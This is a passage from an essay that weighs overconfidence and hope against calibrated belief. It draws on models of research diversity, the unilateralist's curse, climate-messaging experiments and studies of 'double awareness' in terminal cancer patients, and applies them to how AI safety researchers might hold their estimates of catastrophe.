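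The example of the four researchers shows why the strength of the bias might matter. Suppose the fourth researcher, at 0.65, sometimes dismisses a disappointing batch of results. If she dismisses the first round, she keeps testing, and the others can learn from her next ten patients. Now suppose a fifth researcher starts at 0.3 and dismisses every result that favours the new treatment. No result can change his mind, so the field will never agree. A mild bias therefore delays agreement long enough to be useful, but a strong one can prevent it.

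A research group can't easily set its members' bias at the helpful level. Modellers can simulate many levels of bias and see which does best, but a real field has no such comparison to guide it. The benefit also goes to the group, so it gives no individual a reason to trust her own biased judgement.

*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many apparently unrelated habits help groups by keeping more solutions in play while the group makes up its mind. Examples include being slow to change, passing on information imperfectly and having few contacts. If that is right, overconfidence is one of several ways to get this benefit, and we can ask whether the others have fewer drawbacks.

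### Getting the variety without the false belief

Alternatively, a community could require a minimum amount of data before anyone abandons a method, as Rosenstock and colleagues suggest. If the four researchers agreed to treat 200 patients before judging the new treatment, the chance that fewer than half would recover would fall from about 7% to under 0.2%. They could still share all their results and keep honest credences.

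A research community can also keep testing alternatives through deliberate exploration. Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman modelled researchers who usually use the method that has done best so far but try the other one a fixed proportion of the time. When they explore enough, well-connected groups do better than rings, where each researcher sees only two others' results. Zollman explains that people explore less than would be best for the group, because each explorer has to use a method that looks worse while everyone benefits from what she learns.

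Funders can pay for the exploration. In the case where the second approach had a limit of 5%, one person would gain by switching to it if the prize for solving the problem that way were about two and a half times as large. A funder could also hire three people to work on it. Not everyone has to explore, because Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found that a few mavericks can make the researchers who follow others more productive.

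People can also share their private evidence without being overconfident. Zollman describes a bag of red and blue marbles from which each person privately draws three and then announces which colour she thinks is more common. You are fourth in line, you draw two blue and one red, and the three people before you have all said "red". You should say "red" too, and so should everyone with a similar draw after you, so the whole line can be wrong. The economists Antonio Bernardo and Ivo Welch argued in 2001 that overconfident people help here because they trust their own draw and so reveal it to others. But a calibrated person could also reveal her draw by saying, "I drew two blue and one red, but I think red is more common." An AI researcher can likewise publish both her current probability of catastrophe and the one she reached before reading anyone else's.

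The strongest argument for overconfidence is that prizes and salaries may not keep people working on unlikely approaches. A prize comes only at the end, if at all. Someone hired to work on an approach she gives a 5% chance of working may do the minimum, and her funder may lose patience after three years without results. An overconfident researcher keeps going without a salary or encouragement. Kitcher himself lists perseverance and personal investment among the traits that might help a field spread its effort.

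The Canadian inventors are mixed evidence for this argument. Their average return was positive, partly because of a few great successes, so society may have gained from people who overrated their own chances. But society gained nothing from the losses of inventors who continued despite the assessors' lowest grade.

Overconfident people may also keep working on a question after it is settled. A researcher who only demanded more evidence before giving up, as Morton and Paul suggest, would still stop eventually.

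Other people also rely on the field's estimates. Suppose seven researchers say the second approach has a 5% chance and three champions sincerely say 60%. The average is 21.5%, which could badly mislead a funder. The median is still 5%, so she can protect herself by using it as long as champions are a minority of the people she asks, but not if she asks only those working on the approach.

In these models, overconfidence has a small useful role. It can fill gaps left by funding and credit if the overconfident people are few, disagree with one another, and do little harm to others when they fail.

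### When one mistake harms everyone

Kitcher assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer and that a failed attempt does no damage. Under these assumptions, the field succeeds if any member does, so it benefits from a wide range of opinions. For some decisions, a wide range of opinions is a disadvantage, because a single group can cause harm that falls on everyone.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It arises when several people can each take an action that affects them all, and each acts if she thinks the result will be good. Even if nobody is biased, the person who acts will tend to be the one who has overestimated the benefits most. For the same reason, the winner of an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth.

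Suppose ten AI companies could each release a system that would do harm, with a true value of −1 on some scale. Each company estimates the value with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1, and releases the system if its estimate is above zero. Each company then has a 16% chance of releasing the system, but the chance that at least one does is 82%.

Overconfidence makes this worse. If one company's estimates are a full unit too high on average, the chance of a release rises to 89%. If all ten companies' estimates are half a unit too high, the chance is 97.5%. If a release instead required a majority of the companies to judge the system beneficial, unbiased companies would release it in about one case in 500.

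The same researcher can therefore help her field in one role and endanger it in another. The champion who moved to the approach with a 5% limit raised the field's chance of success by 2.4 points, but if her work also carried a 3% chance of an accident as bad as success would be good, the field would be better off without her. An alignment researcher whose method visibly fails has mostly wasted her own time, but if the method only seems to work and a company relies on it to release a dangerous system, her error endangers everyone.

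Bostrom and his colleagues propose that people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They can pool their evidence before anyone acts, ask themselves why nobody else has acted and lower their estimate accordingly, or defer to a vote or an institution. An overconfident person is badly placed to use the second method, because she already attributes the others' reluctance to error.

The curse can also favour pessimists. If any one of ten groups could block a project with a true value of +1, the same arithmetic gives an 82% chance that at least one would block it by mistake. A campaigner who is too sure of disaster can block a good project as easily as a company head who is too sure of success can release something dangerous.

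A general habit of deferring would have a downside, because lone dissenters are sometimes right. Du Toit could spend years on continental drift without deferring to anyone, since he put nobody else at risk. A company that is alone in thinking its new system is safe should wait until the others are persuaded, even though it will occasionally turn out to be right.

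## What climate campaigners and experiments show about hope and despair

Climate campaigners have to keep people working on a problem that often looks hopeless, and they have argued for years about whether hope or fear is better at motivating them. Psychologists have tested parts of this argument in experiments with tens of thousands of people.

### The dispute over doomism

Critics use "doomism" for the belief that it is too late to prevent a climate catastrophe. Michael Mann, a climate scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, attacks it in his 2021 book *The New Climate War* and suggests that it may now do more harm than denying climate change. He thinks doomists overstate the science, for example by misreading research on tipping points, beyond which parts of the climate system would keep changing by themselves. He also thinks people who believe all is lost stop pressing for cuts in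 emissions, and that opponents of climate action encourage doomism for this reason.

*Existential therapy for the end of civilisation* (Szumer, 2021) cites an Australian survey in which the share of people who thought it was too late to deal with global warming rose from 15% in 2006 to 28% in 2019. The survey suggests that doomism is spreading, but not that it stops people acting. Some people who never wanted to act may find it convenient to think it's too late.

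Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability leadership, took nearly the opposite view in his 2018 paper "Deep Adaptation". He told readers that climate change had made the collapse of society inevitable in the near term, and that hoping to avoid collapse was keeping them from preparing for it. Critics objected that the science didn't support his forecast. In a revised version in 2020, he wrote that he believed collapse to be inevitable, presenting the forecast as his own credence rather than as fact. Bendell also said that students he asked to consider collapse inevitable didn't become apathetic if they had other people's support. They had chosen to study with him, though, so other people might react differently.

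Some writers treat the climate catastrophe as having already happened. The political theorist Mathias Thaler calls them "eco-miserabilists". They include the American writer Roy Scranton, who declared that "this civilization is already dead". They think faith in new technology or ordinary protest keeps people attached to the way of life that causes the damage, and delays mourning and adapting. Thaler thinks they still have a hope without a definite object, like the one Lear describes. Andreas Malm, who defends sabotage of fossil-fuel infrastructure, replies that this kind of despair makes itself true by persuading people not to resist. That could happen if a whole movement despaired, but one reader's despair would change very little.

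Scranton was terrified of driving through Baghdad, so each morning he imagined being killed, then told himself that he was already dead and only had to bring the others back alive. Bratman's soldier plans his day on the assumption that he will survive it, but Scranton could do his job while assuming the opposite, so a useful working assumption doesn't have to be hopeful. It helped him only because there were other people he could save. If he had also assumed that the rest of the convoy was dead, he would have had no reason to drive carefully.

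Joanna Macy and Chris Johnstone avoid the dispute about the facts in their 2012 book *Active Hope*. *The hope wheel*, a paper on climate education, quotes their description of hope as "something we do rather than have". They ask people to look clearly at the situation, decide what they hope for, and take steps in that direction. None of this requires a forecast, and they say it doesn't require optimism either. (Mara van der Lugt's 2025 book *Hopeful Pessimism* defends a similar combination.)

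Mann's and Bendell's forecasts both fit their views about motivation suspiciously well. Mann thinks the outlook is better than doomists say and that saying so will help people act, while Bendell thinks it is worse than campaigners say and that saying so will help people prepare. But whether society will collapse and what encourages people are separate questions, the first for climate science and social science and the second for psychology. The odds could be terrible and the truth about them discouraging, so that honesty would do some harm, and neither man's position accounts for that possibility.

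The dispute is also partly about words. In the comments on thinc.blog's *A Climate Scientist Pushes Back on Doomism*, one reader insists that "we are doomed", meaning that some very bad things will certainly happen, and says that we should cut emissions as fast as possible. Another answers that most people who hear "we're doomed" will take it as advice to give up. The two readers may have similar forecasts, but they disagree about how the word "doomed" affects an audience.

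### Good news about progress

In 2014, global carbon emissions stopped growing for the first time in 40 years. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, tested whether news of this kind would encourage people. They gave 431 people an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in reducing emissions. Readers of the optimistic message felt less at risk from climate change, and less distressed about it, than readers of the pessimistic one. As a result, they were less motivated to help reduce it. The optimistic message didn't make people feel more capable of helping, although its supporters had predicted it would. In a separate study of 574 people, Hornsey and Fielding found that negative emotions were strongly related to motivation, while hopeful emotions were related to it much more weakly.

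It was partly reasonable for people to feel less at risk, since slower growth in emissions does mean less danger. The experiment therefore doesn't cleanly show that optimism itself makes people less motivated, because the message changed what they believed about the danger and their motivation followed. Similarly, an alignment researcher who reads a year of good test results might start going home earlier. That would be sensible if the results justified it, but she may relax more than the results warrant.

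Other experiments support positive messages. *Optimistic Environmental Messaging Increases State Optimism and in vivo Pro-environmental Behavior* (2022) reports that optimistic messages temporarily made people more optimistic, which led them to behave in greener ways that the researchers could observe. In an older experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, participants read articles with the same facts from the United Nations' climate panel but different endings. Half read warnings of apocalyptic consequences, and the other half read about possible solutions, such as technology that could reduce emissions. Those who read about solutions were more open to believing in global warming and had more faith in science's ability to deal with it. The dire ending made some readers more sceptical, particularly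 those who believed strongly that the world is just.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Hornsey and Fielding's optimistic message described what the world had already achieved, which suggests that less remains to be done. The article about solutions described what people could still do, without playing down the danger. The experiments also measured different things, mainly motivation in one and whether people accepted that the problem existed in the other.

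### Eleven interventions in 63 countries

Researchers usually test one message at a time, on different people and with different measures, so the results are hard to compare. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, avoided this problem by testing 11 interventions at once on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They randomly assigned each person to one intervention or to a control group, which read a passage from *Great Expectations*. They then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and willingness to share a climate fact on social media.

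Finally, participants could do tedious work to plant real trees. The task was to search pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and each completed page, up to eight, paid for one tree.

| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Change compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel closer in place and time | +2.3% |
| Support for climate policies | Writing a letter for a child to read in the future | +2.6% |
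| Willingness to share a climate fact | A "doom and gloom" text | +12.1% |
| Trees planted | None | No increase |

The gloomy text was by far the most effective at getting people to share information, but it reduced the number of trees they planted. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest helplessness as one explanation, since people who have just read about an enormous disaster may see little point in planting a tree. If so, the result supports Mann's claim about motivation.

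Helplessness can't be the whole explanation, because three other interventions also appeared to reduce tree planting. Two of them, the letter to a child and an appeal to work together, are not obviously frightening. The interventions that reduced planting also took the longest, so participants may have run out of time or patience. After adjusting for the time people spent, five interventions increased planting, though the gloomy text was not among them. More than half the control group completed all eight pages, which left limited room for any message to increase planting.

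The gloomy text also reduced support for climate policies among people who already doubted climate change. This agrees with the older experiment, in which dire endings made some readers more sceptical. Alignment researchers are already convinced of the danger, so they have less reason to worry about this effect on one another, but they may have to worry about it when they speak to unconvinced officials.

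In a related experiment, academics and members of the public tried to predict some of these results for the American participants. Neither group predicted the effects on tree planting well, even compared with simple rules such as assuming no effect. People also greatly overestimated how much optimism would improve test scores in Tenney and colleagues' experiments. So the confidence of experienced campaigners is weak evidence that hope, or fear, gets people to act.

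### What people are hopeful about

Hope may have had mixed results in these experiments because people can be hopeful for different reasons. The Swedish psychologist Maria Ojala distinguishes constructive hope from hope based on denying how serious climate change is. As *Pro-Environmental Behavior and Climate Change Anxiety, Perception, Hope, and Despair* explains, constructive hope rests on confidence that people can limit climate change by acting together, and it is associated with greener behaviour and more political commitment. Hope based on denial is associated with less green behaviour.

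Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) describes a study that separated constructive doubt, such as thinking that most people are unwilling to act, from fatalistic doubt, such as thinking that humans can't affect the climate because "you can't fight Mother Nature". People with more constructive doubt were more willing to contact officials, sign petitions and support climate policies, as were people with more constructive hope. People with more false hope or fatalistic doubt were less willing. So people can doubt that others will act and still want to act themselves, but they are less likely to if they think that nothing anyone does will matter.

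Geiger, Dwyer and Swim (2023), in *Hopium or empowering hope*, combined 46 studies of hope and climate engagement, which included acting, intending to act, supporting policies and looking for information. ("Hopium" is a joke word for hope that sedates people like opium.) The correlation depended heavily on what people were hopeful about:

| Object of hope | Studies | Correlation with engagement |
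|---|---|---|
| Actions that people could take, alone or with others | 7 | 0.40 |
| A goal or solution | 13 | 0.26 |
| A message they had just seen | 9 | 0.25 |
| Life in general | 3 | 0.20 |
| Climate change in general | 9 | 0.13 |
| The problem being minor or solving itself | 5 | −0.40 |

These correlations don't show that hope causes action, because all the purely correlational studies measured both at one point in time. People may become hopeful because they joined a campaign.

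The experiments in the same review found much less. On average, messages and activities meant to inspire hope increased engagement by only 0.08 standard deviations, compared with about 0.3 for mental contrasting. The most common kind, which told people that society could deal with climate change, had an effect of 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Two long programmes had a much larger effect, 0.49, but those studies compared participants before and after without a control group, so the participants might have changed anyway.

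The successful messages may have worked for reasons other than hope. Excluding one unusual study, messages that made people more hopeful didn't make them more engaged. Geiger and colleagues also cite research in which the link between hope and engagement disappeared, or even reversed, after adjusting for people's sense that their own or their group's actions could make a difference. If this sense of efficacy produces both hope and action, raising hope by other means won't do much to increase action.

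This helps anyone who wants to keep an honest credence, because a person can think her actions make a difference while thinking the overall odds are poor. As with mental contrasting, a researcher can keep her forecast unchanged and draw motivation from an experiment she expects to finish.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Troy et al. (2025), in *Can you picture it*, describe an active debate between those who think frightening messages make people feel helpless and those who think reassuring ones make them complacent.

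*Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change* (2025) suggests that optimism may lead to complacency. It reports that people took in good news about the climate more readily than bad news, and that those with more of this bias later did less for the environment. The result is tentative because the bias appeared only in a large enough sample, and the dispute over Sharot's work showed how easily measures of it can mislead. If the result holds, it is what Clifford would have predicted for people who believe what comforts them.

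Mann has since helped run experiments on motivation. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025) compares many ways of encouraging Americans to act. One popular method, telling people the size of their own carbon footprint, failed to motivate them, which suggests that accurate information about their part in a problem isn't enough. In a follow-up, *Reply to Loh and Ren* (2025), Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues point out that 73% of Americans and 86% of people worldwide already believe that climate change is happening. They think getting believers to act may achieve more than persuading deniers.

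Moral arguments can also move people to act, since someone can accept a duty to act without first deciding how likely success is. *Mobilising climate action with moral appeals in a smartphone-based 8-week field experiment* (2025) reports that people who received moral arguments through an app recorded civic and political climate actions at a 34% higher rate than the control group. These actions included joining a campaign group, talking to friends and looking up information. The difference in active days was smaller, about 18 out of 56 compared with 16 for the control group.

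In *A climate action intervention increases four psychological motivators*, Castiglione, Brick and colleagues (2026) gave 31 university students in the Netherlands a six-week course meant to strengthen 12 psychological influences on climate action. They compared the students with a control group of 27 and followed up after three months. Four of the 12 influences increased, as did advocacy, activism and civic participation. The course lasted much longer than a typical message and, unlike the two long programmes in Geiger's review, had a control group. But 58 people are too few to measure its effect precisely, and it is hard to tell from the study which part of the course helped.

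### Bad news with something to do

Campaigners who soften bad news assume that the blunt version would discourage people. The most direct test would give everyone the same facts, worded bluntly for some and gently for others. Three studies in Geiger's review come close to this. Some people read that conditions could stay as they are if the world acts, and others read that conditions will get much worse if it doesn't. The gentle version produced slightly less engagement (about 0.19 standard deviations), though the difference could be due to chance.

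A 2022 experiment by Armbruster, Manchanda and Vo, on students in Canada, also tested whether people need to know that something can be done. They varied whether the message stressed losses and whether it gave people a sense that action could work. Geiger and colleagues report that the most effective message did both. It inspired less hope than a more positive message with the same information about action, but increased support for climate policies more. This fits an older theory of fear appeals, which holds that people respond best when they see both a serious risk and a workable response to it.

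Accurate bad news seems to motivate people about as well as softened news, and perhaps better, if it comes with something useful to do. Suppose the head of a laboratory has to tell her team that their method for detecting deception missed 40 of 100 cases (the figures are invented). She could stress that it missed 70 last year, or show them which three kinds of deception account for most of the misses. She should report last year's figure either way, since the team needs it to estimate the method's chances. But if Hornsey and Fielding are right, she shouldn't expect that figure to make anyone work harder. Showing them the three kinds of deception is more likely to, and it doesn't require anyone to overestimate the method.

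### How far this applies to AI

Climate damage increases gradually with warming. Szumer points out that the difference between 1.5 and 4 degrees is massive, and that political choices in the next few decades will largely determine where we end up. A campaigner who concludes that the world will miss 1.5 degrees can therefore start working for 1.8, and further effort will almost never be pointless. This is one of the best arguments against climate doomism, but it carries over poorly to extinction, because humanity either survives or doesn't. If an AI whose goal was to kill everyone were already beyond human control, it might be too late. The argument does apply to outcomes in which people survive but lose some control of their future, because they could lose more or less control.

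Climate campaigners can also see results, such as a coal plant closing, but an AI safety researcher who lowers the probability of extinction from 10.0% to 9.9% will never see the difference. Campaigners usually know of some action that would help, whereas researchers disagree about whether whole lines of alignment work are useful. If a sense of efficacy motivates people, a researcher may have trouble finding an honest source of it, because she can be confident that an experiment will produce information but not that the information will save anyone.

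Most participants in the climate studies were students or members of the public, often somewhat concerned about the climate but not doing much about it. Geiger's review includes only one study of climate activists. A message that persuades a student to sign a petition may do nothing for someone who has worked on the problem for ten years and already knows the bad news. The experiments mostly measured whether people would start acting, whereas the difficulty for an experienced campaigner is continuing. Only three of the experiments in the review measured engagement at a later time.

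Intentions are also weak evidence of what people will do. In Vlasceanu's study, the gloomy text made people more willing to share a post but less willing to do tedious work, so anyone who measured only sharing would have judged the text very effective. Geiger and colleagues didn't find that hopeful messages affected intentions more than they affected measured behaviour. The estimated effect was larger on behaviour (0.19) than on intentions (0.05), but the difference could easily be chance. The behaviours in such studies also tend to take only minutes, as the search for Waldo did.

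## How people with terminal illness hold grim and hopeful outlooks together

Most of the climate experiments lasted minutes, but people with incurable cancer may live with a grim prognosis for years. Doctors and psychologists have studied how some of them accept the prognosis and still take part in life.

### Double awareness

"Double awareness" is the ability to engage meaningfully in life while being aware of one's death and preparing for it. The psychiatrist Gary Rodin and the palliative care doctor Camilla Zimmermann coined the term in 2008, according to *Measuring double awareness in patients with advanced cancer* (McConnell, Miljanovski and colleagues, 2023). *"Double awareness" in psychotherapy for patients living with advanced cancer* (Colosimo, Nissim and colleagues) defines it similarly.

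People with terminal illness can hold grim and hopeful outlooks together while keeping a single forecast. A woman who expects to die within a year can sign her will one day and go to choir practice the next without changing her estimate of how long she has.

McConnell and colleagues drafted a 41-item questionnaire on double awareness. Some items cover engagement in life, such as connection with other people, and the rest cover thinking about death and planning for it. A patient with double awareness would score high on both parts. Someone who scored high only on thinking about death might be neglecting the rest of their life. Reviewers rejected the item "It is important to me to stay hopeful" because most people would agree with it. Only five patients had tried the questionnaire, and nobody had tested whether people who score high on both parts cope better.

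The interviews in *Double awareness* (Burgers, van den Bent and colleagues, 2022) give a better idea of what double awareness looks like. They were with 46 people in the Netherlands, aged 23 to 44, who had no reasonable hope of a cure. One man arranged to discuss euthanasia with his general practitioner, although another doctor had told him it was too early. He described the result as a plan on a bookshelf that he could take down when he needed it. Making such arrangements gave some people enough peace to put the subject aside. One student's prognosis gave her a reason to get on with her life, and she was marrying earlier than she had intended because she didn't know how long she had.

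### Denial and the movement of attention

People with double awareness accept their prognosis but don't think about it all the time, unlike people in denial, who don't accept it. About half of the people Burgers and colleagues interviewed suppressed thoughts about cancer and death, and some didn't want to know their prognosis. The researchers say this didn't mean they were completely in denial about their illness.

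Hope can be hard to separate from belief, though. One woman said aloud every day while meditating that she believed she would be cured. It felt crazy at first, but she noticed that the more often she said it, the more she believed it. Her experience resembles that of the debaters who came to believe the side they had to argue for. Six of the 46 people said their treatment was meant to cure them.

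Some patients prepare for death while also denying that they are in mortal danger, a state the psychiatrist Avery Weisman called "middle knowledge". It is hard to distinguish from double awareness by patients' actions, since patients in either state may make a will. A doctor would have to ask them what they expect to happen.

Advisory Board's *existential slap* (2017) reports Rodin's view that patients move back and forth between denial and acceptance. Doctors used to think patients were in one or the other. *Negotiating Mortality*, a 2026 review of research on pancreatic cancer, reports that patients felt closer to death when they had worrying symptoms, and further from it after reassuring test results or during stable periods.

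Some of this movement is a rational response to evidence, because a bad scan should lower a patient's estimate of the time she has left. But if she expects to live six months while in the waiting room and three years while at a birthday party, with no news in between, her attention is changing her credence, which double awareness doesn't require.

Good news can also be hard to take in. Omlin and Nestor, in *Navigating Difficult Waters*, describe treating Mark, a man in his sixties with a rare testicular cancer that had spread to his liver. He planned his funeral and accepted that he would die very soon. When a drug unexpectedly stabilised the cancer, he became more depressed, and the extra time felt "like a heavy weight". His doctors write that seriously ill people sometimes find it easier to expect the worst than to be torn between hope and despair. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* describes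 its writer's similar temptation to push p(doom) up.

### CALM therapy

Rodin and his colleagues developed a short talking therapy for patients with advanced cancer, called Managing Cancer and Living Meaningfully (CALM). *Psychotherapeutic Approach for Advanced Illness* explains that it aims to support double awareness, usually in three to six sessions over three to six months. The sessions cover four subjects:

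- symptoms and relations with doctors and nurses
- changes in the patient's sense of self and close relationships
- meaning and purpose
- the future, hope and mortality

The therapist helps the patient reflect on her feelings and distinguish them from facts. A patient who feels that nothing is worth doing can then ask whether that is true this month. The therapist doesn't try to make her think positively.

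In *Managing Cancer and Living Meaningfully (CALM)*, Rodin, Lo and colleagues (2018) tested CALM on 305 patients at a Toronto cancer centre. They randomly assigned 151 to CALM plus usual care and 154 to usual care alone. The main measure was a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27.

| | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| How much lower the CALM group scored (points) | 1.09 | 1.29 |
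| Effect size (standard deviations) | 0.23 | 0.29 |

These effects are small, and the researchers treat 5 points as the smallest change that matters to a patient. But many participants weren't depressed to begin with. Among those who had noticeable symptoms, the odds of improving by at least 5 points were about three times as high with CALM. After six months, CALM patients also felt better prepared for the end of life, so people could prepare for death without becoming more depressed.

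The patients knew which treatment they were getting, and the usual care mostly didn't include psychotherapy, so CALM may have worked because someone kind and skilled spent hours listening. In 2020 Anja Mehnert and colleagues reported a German trial that compared CALM with ordinary supportive counselling. Depression fell equally in both groups.

The Toronto trial didn't measure double awareness, because no questionnaire for it existed. It also didn't measure how accurately patients judged their prognosis. It therefore can't show that double awareness caused the improvement. CALM eased distress about death in patients who began with a moderate amount, but not in those who began with the least or the most. Rodin and colleagues suggest that the most distressed may have been too overwhelmed to talk about dying.

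CALM also did not appear to prolong life. A year after the trial ended, 109 of the 151 CALM patients had died, compared with 97 of the 154 other patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Effectiveness of Managing Cancer and Living Meaningfully Therapy on Health‐Related Outcomes*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found a larger average effect on depression (0.65 standard deviations) across six studies with 745 patients. But the results varied so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to what a new patient should expect.

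### What a mistaken prognosis does to choices

*Prognostic Awareness and Discussions of Incurability* cites a meta-analysis in which fewer than half of patients with advanced cancer accurately understood their prognosis.

In 1998 Jane Weeks and colleagues published a study of 917 patients in American hospitals who had advanced lung cancer or colon cancer that had spread to the liver. Patients and their doctors estimated the patients' chances of living six months, and patients chose between treatment meant to extend life and care meant to relieve pain. The doctors were fairly accurate, but the patients were too optimistic.

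Patients who expected to live at least six months had 2.6 times the odds of preferring life-extending treatment compared with patients who saw at least a 10% chance of dying sooner. For example, if 40% of the second group preferred it, about 63% of the first group would have. The odds ratio was 8.5 among patients who put their chance of living six months above 90% when their doctors put it at 10% or less.

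Weeks and colleagues found that patients who preferred life-extending treatment were more likely to undergo aggressive treatment. These patients were no more likely to be alive six months later, after adjusting for how ill they were.

The study doesn't prove that optimism caused the choices, because people who badly want more treatment may persuade themselves that it will work. Choosing aggressive treatment at poor odds also isn't always a mistake. A patient who knows she has a 5% chance may want to take it so that she can see her grandchild born, but if she thinks the chance is 90%, she is giving up comfort without realizing that the treatment will probably fail.

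Knowing that their disease is fatal also helps patients decide when to stop treatment. In *The Facilitating Role of Chemotherapy in the Palliative Phase of Cancer*, patients with this awareness thought more about what treatment was for, and one wanted to stop if it became too gruelling for the benefit it brought. Patients without this awareness tended to avoid the subject.

Better care can improve patients' understanding. Jennifer Temel and colleagues randomly assigned 151 people with newly diagnosed metastatic lung cancer to ordinary cancer treatment, with or without early palliative care. In 2010 they reported that the early palliative care group had a better quality of life and less depression. This group also received less aggressive care at the end of life, yet lived a median of 11.6 months, compared with 8.9 for the others. (Later trials haven't consistently found longer survival.)

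In a 2011 analysis of the same trial, about a third of the patients believed at first that their cancer was curable. Over time, 82.5% of the early palliative care group kept or developed an accurate view, compared with 59.6% of the others. Among patients who had early palliative care, 9.4% of those with an accurate view received intravenous chemotherapy near the end of life, compared with 50% of those without one. Temel's team randomized the care but not the patients' views, so other differences between patients may explain part of that gap.

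### When accuracy hurts

Many cancer doctors hesitate to discuss the end of life because they fear upsetting patients, and knowing the prognosis can be distressing. Ryan Nipp and colleagues (2017) studied 350 people recently diagnosed with incurable lung or digestive cancers. Those who described themselves as terminally ill had a worse quality of life and more depression and anxiety. The link was weaker among people who used certain ways of coping, such as looking for something good in their situation.

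*Death talk* cites a study that points the opposite way. Among people with cancer in their last weeks, depression was almost three times as common in those who didn't acknowledge their prognosis. Nipp's patients had only just learned they were incurable, so timing may explain some of the difference. Most of the people in Advisory Board's account said the shock of realising they would die lasted two or three months, though a few had lasting psychological problems.

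Whether patients are at peace with their prognosis also seems to matter. *Dignity Therapy Led by Nurses or Chaplains* describes a study of 280 patients with advanced cancer, of whom 17.5% were both at peace and aware of their prognosis. Those patients were less distressed than the others and had planned more of their care. But people who are at peace are less distressed almost by definition, so the study doesn't show how a doctor could help a frightened patient find peace.

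All these studies are correlational, and patients who feel worse may be more likely to call themselves terminally ill because they are sicker. The evidence supports telling people the truth with some care and continuing to see them afterwards, but not promising them that the truth will make them feel better.

### Hoping for the best and preparing for the worst

The best-known advice on holding both outlooks comes from a 2003 article by the doctors Anthony Back, Robert Arnold and Timothy Quill, "Hope for the Best, and Prepare for the Worst". They thought doctors and patients often behave as if they must choose between hoping for recovery and preparing for death. They advised doctors to give both subjects equal time and not to force patients to prepare before they are ready. A doctor might ask a patient what she hopes for, and then whether she has thought about what she would want if things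 went badly.

Doctors have found ways to express a wish without making a forecast. By saying "I wish we had a treatment that could cure you", a doctor shows the patient support while making clear that no such treatment exists. A widely used American guide to these conversations suggests that doctors say they hope the patient will live well for a long time and also worry that the patient could become ill quickly, then propose preparing for that.

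What patients hope for can also change. In *Ten minutes to midnight*, a study of people with advanced lung disease, a wife said that you don't give up hope even with chronic diseases. Asked what she hoped for, she answered, "an easy death."

This advice comes mainly from clinical experience. It works well when hoping and preparing don't compete, which is usually the case, since a patient can have chemotherapy and appoint someone to make decisions for her in the same week. But sometimes she has to choose. American patients who enter hospice care under Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, generally give up treatment meant to cure their illness, and a patient needs to know the odds to make that decision.

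### How far the model fits AI catastrophe

People with terminal illness can expect to die soon and still live engaged lives. Similarly, an alignment researcher with a p(doom) of 90% can enjoy her sister's wedding without lowering her estimate or being in denial. She may find this hard, as some of the patients did.

However, an AI catastrophe is uncertain, unlike the patient's death. Doctors can base a prognosis on thousands of earlier patients, but nobody has such records for advanced AI. A patient who accepts that she will die of her cancer usually believes something true. A researcher who accepts extinction as certain when her evidence supports a 60% chance has made the same mistake as Clifford's agitators. When the news improves, she may also react as Mark did and be slow to take up a worthwhile new plan.

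Preparing for the worst also differs between terminal illness and AI risk. Patients write wills and letters and think about what they will leave behind, but those preparations depend on other people surviving. Similar preparations make sense for AI disasters that leave survivors, but make very little sense for extinction, where the only useful preparation is to make it less likely.

Few people besides her family and doctors rely on a patient's estimate of her own survival. She can choose not to know her odds, because her doctor knows them and can plan her care. An AI safety researcher is often in the doctor's position, because funders and officials rely on her estimate. She can avoid the subject at dinner, as a patient might, but she can't choose not to know the odds when an official asks for them.

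CALM also aims to help people live well in the time they have. The Toronto trial judged it by its effect on depression, and it wasn't expected to save anyone. Yudkowsky's "dignity", by contrast, measures humanity's odds of survival. A similar therapy might make alignment researchers less depressed without improving their research. That would be worthwhile for their sake, but it wouldn't help them choose a project. For that choice, the more relevant evidence is Weeks's finding that patients who overestimated their chances tended to choose harsher treatment.
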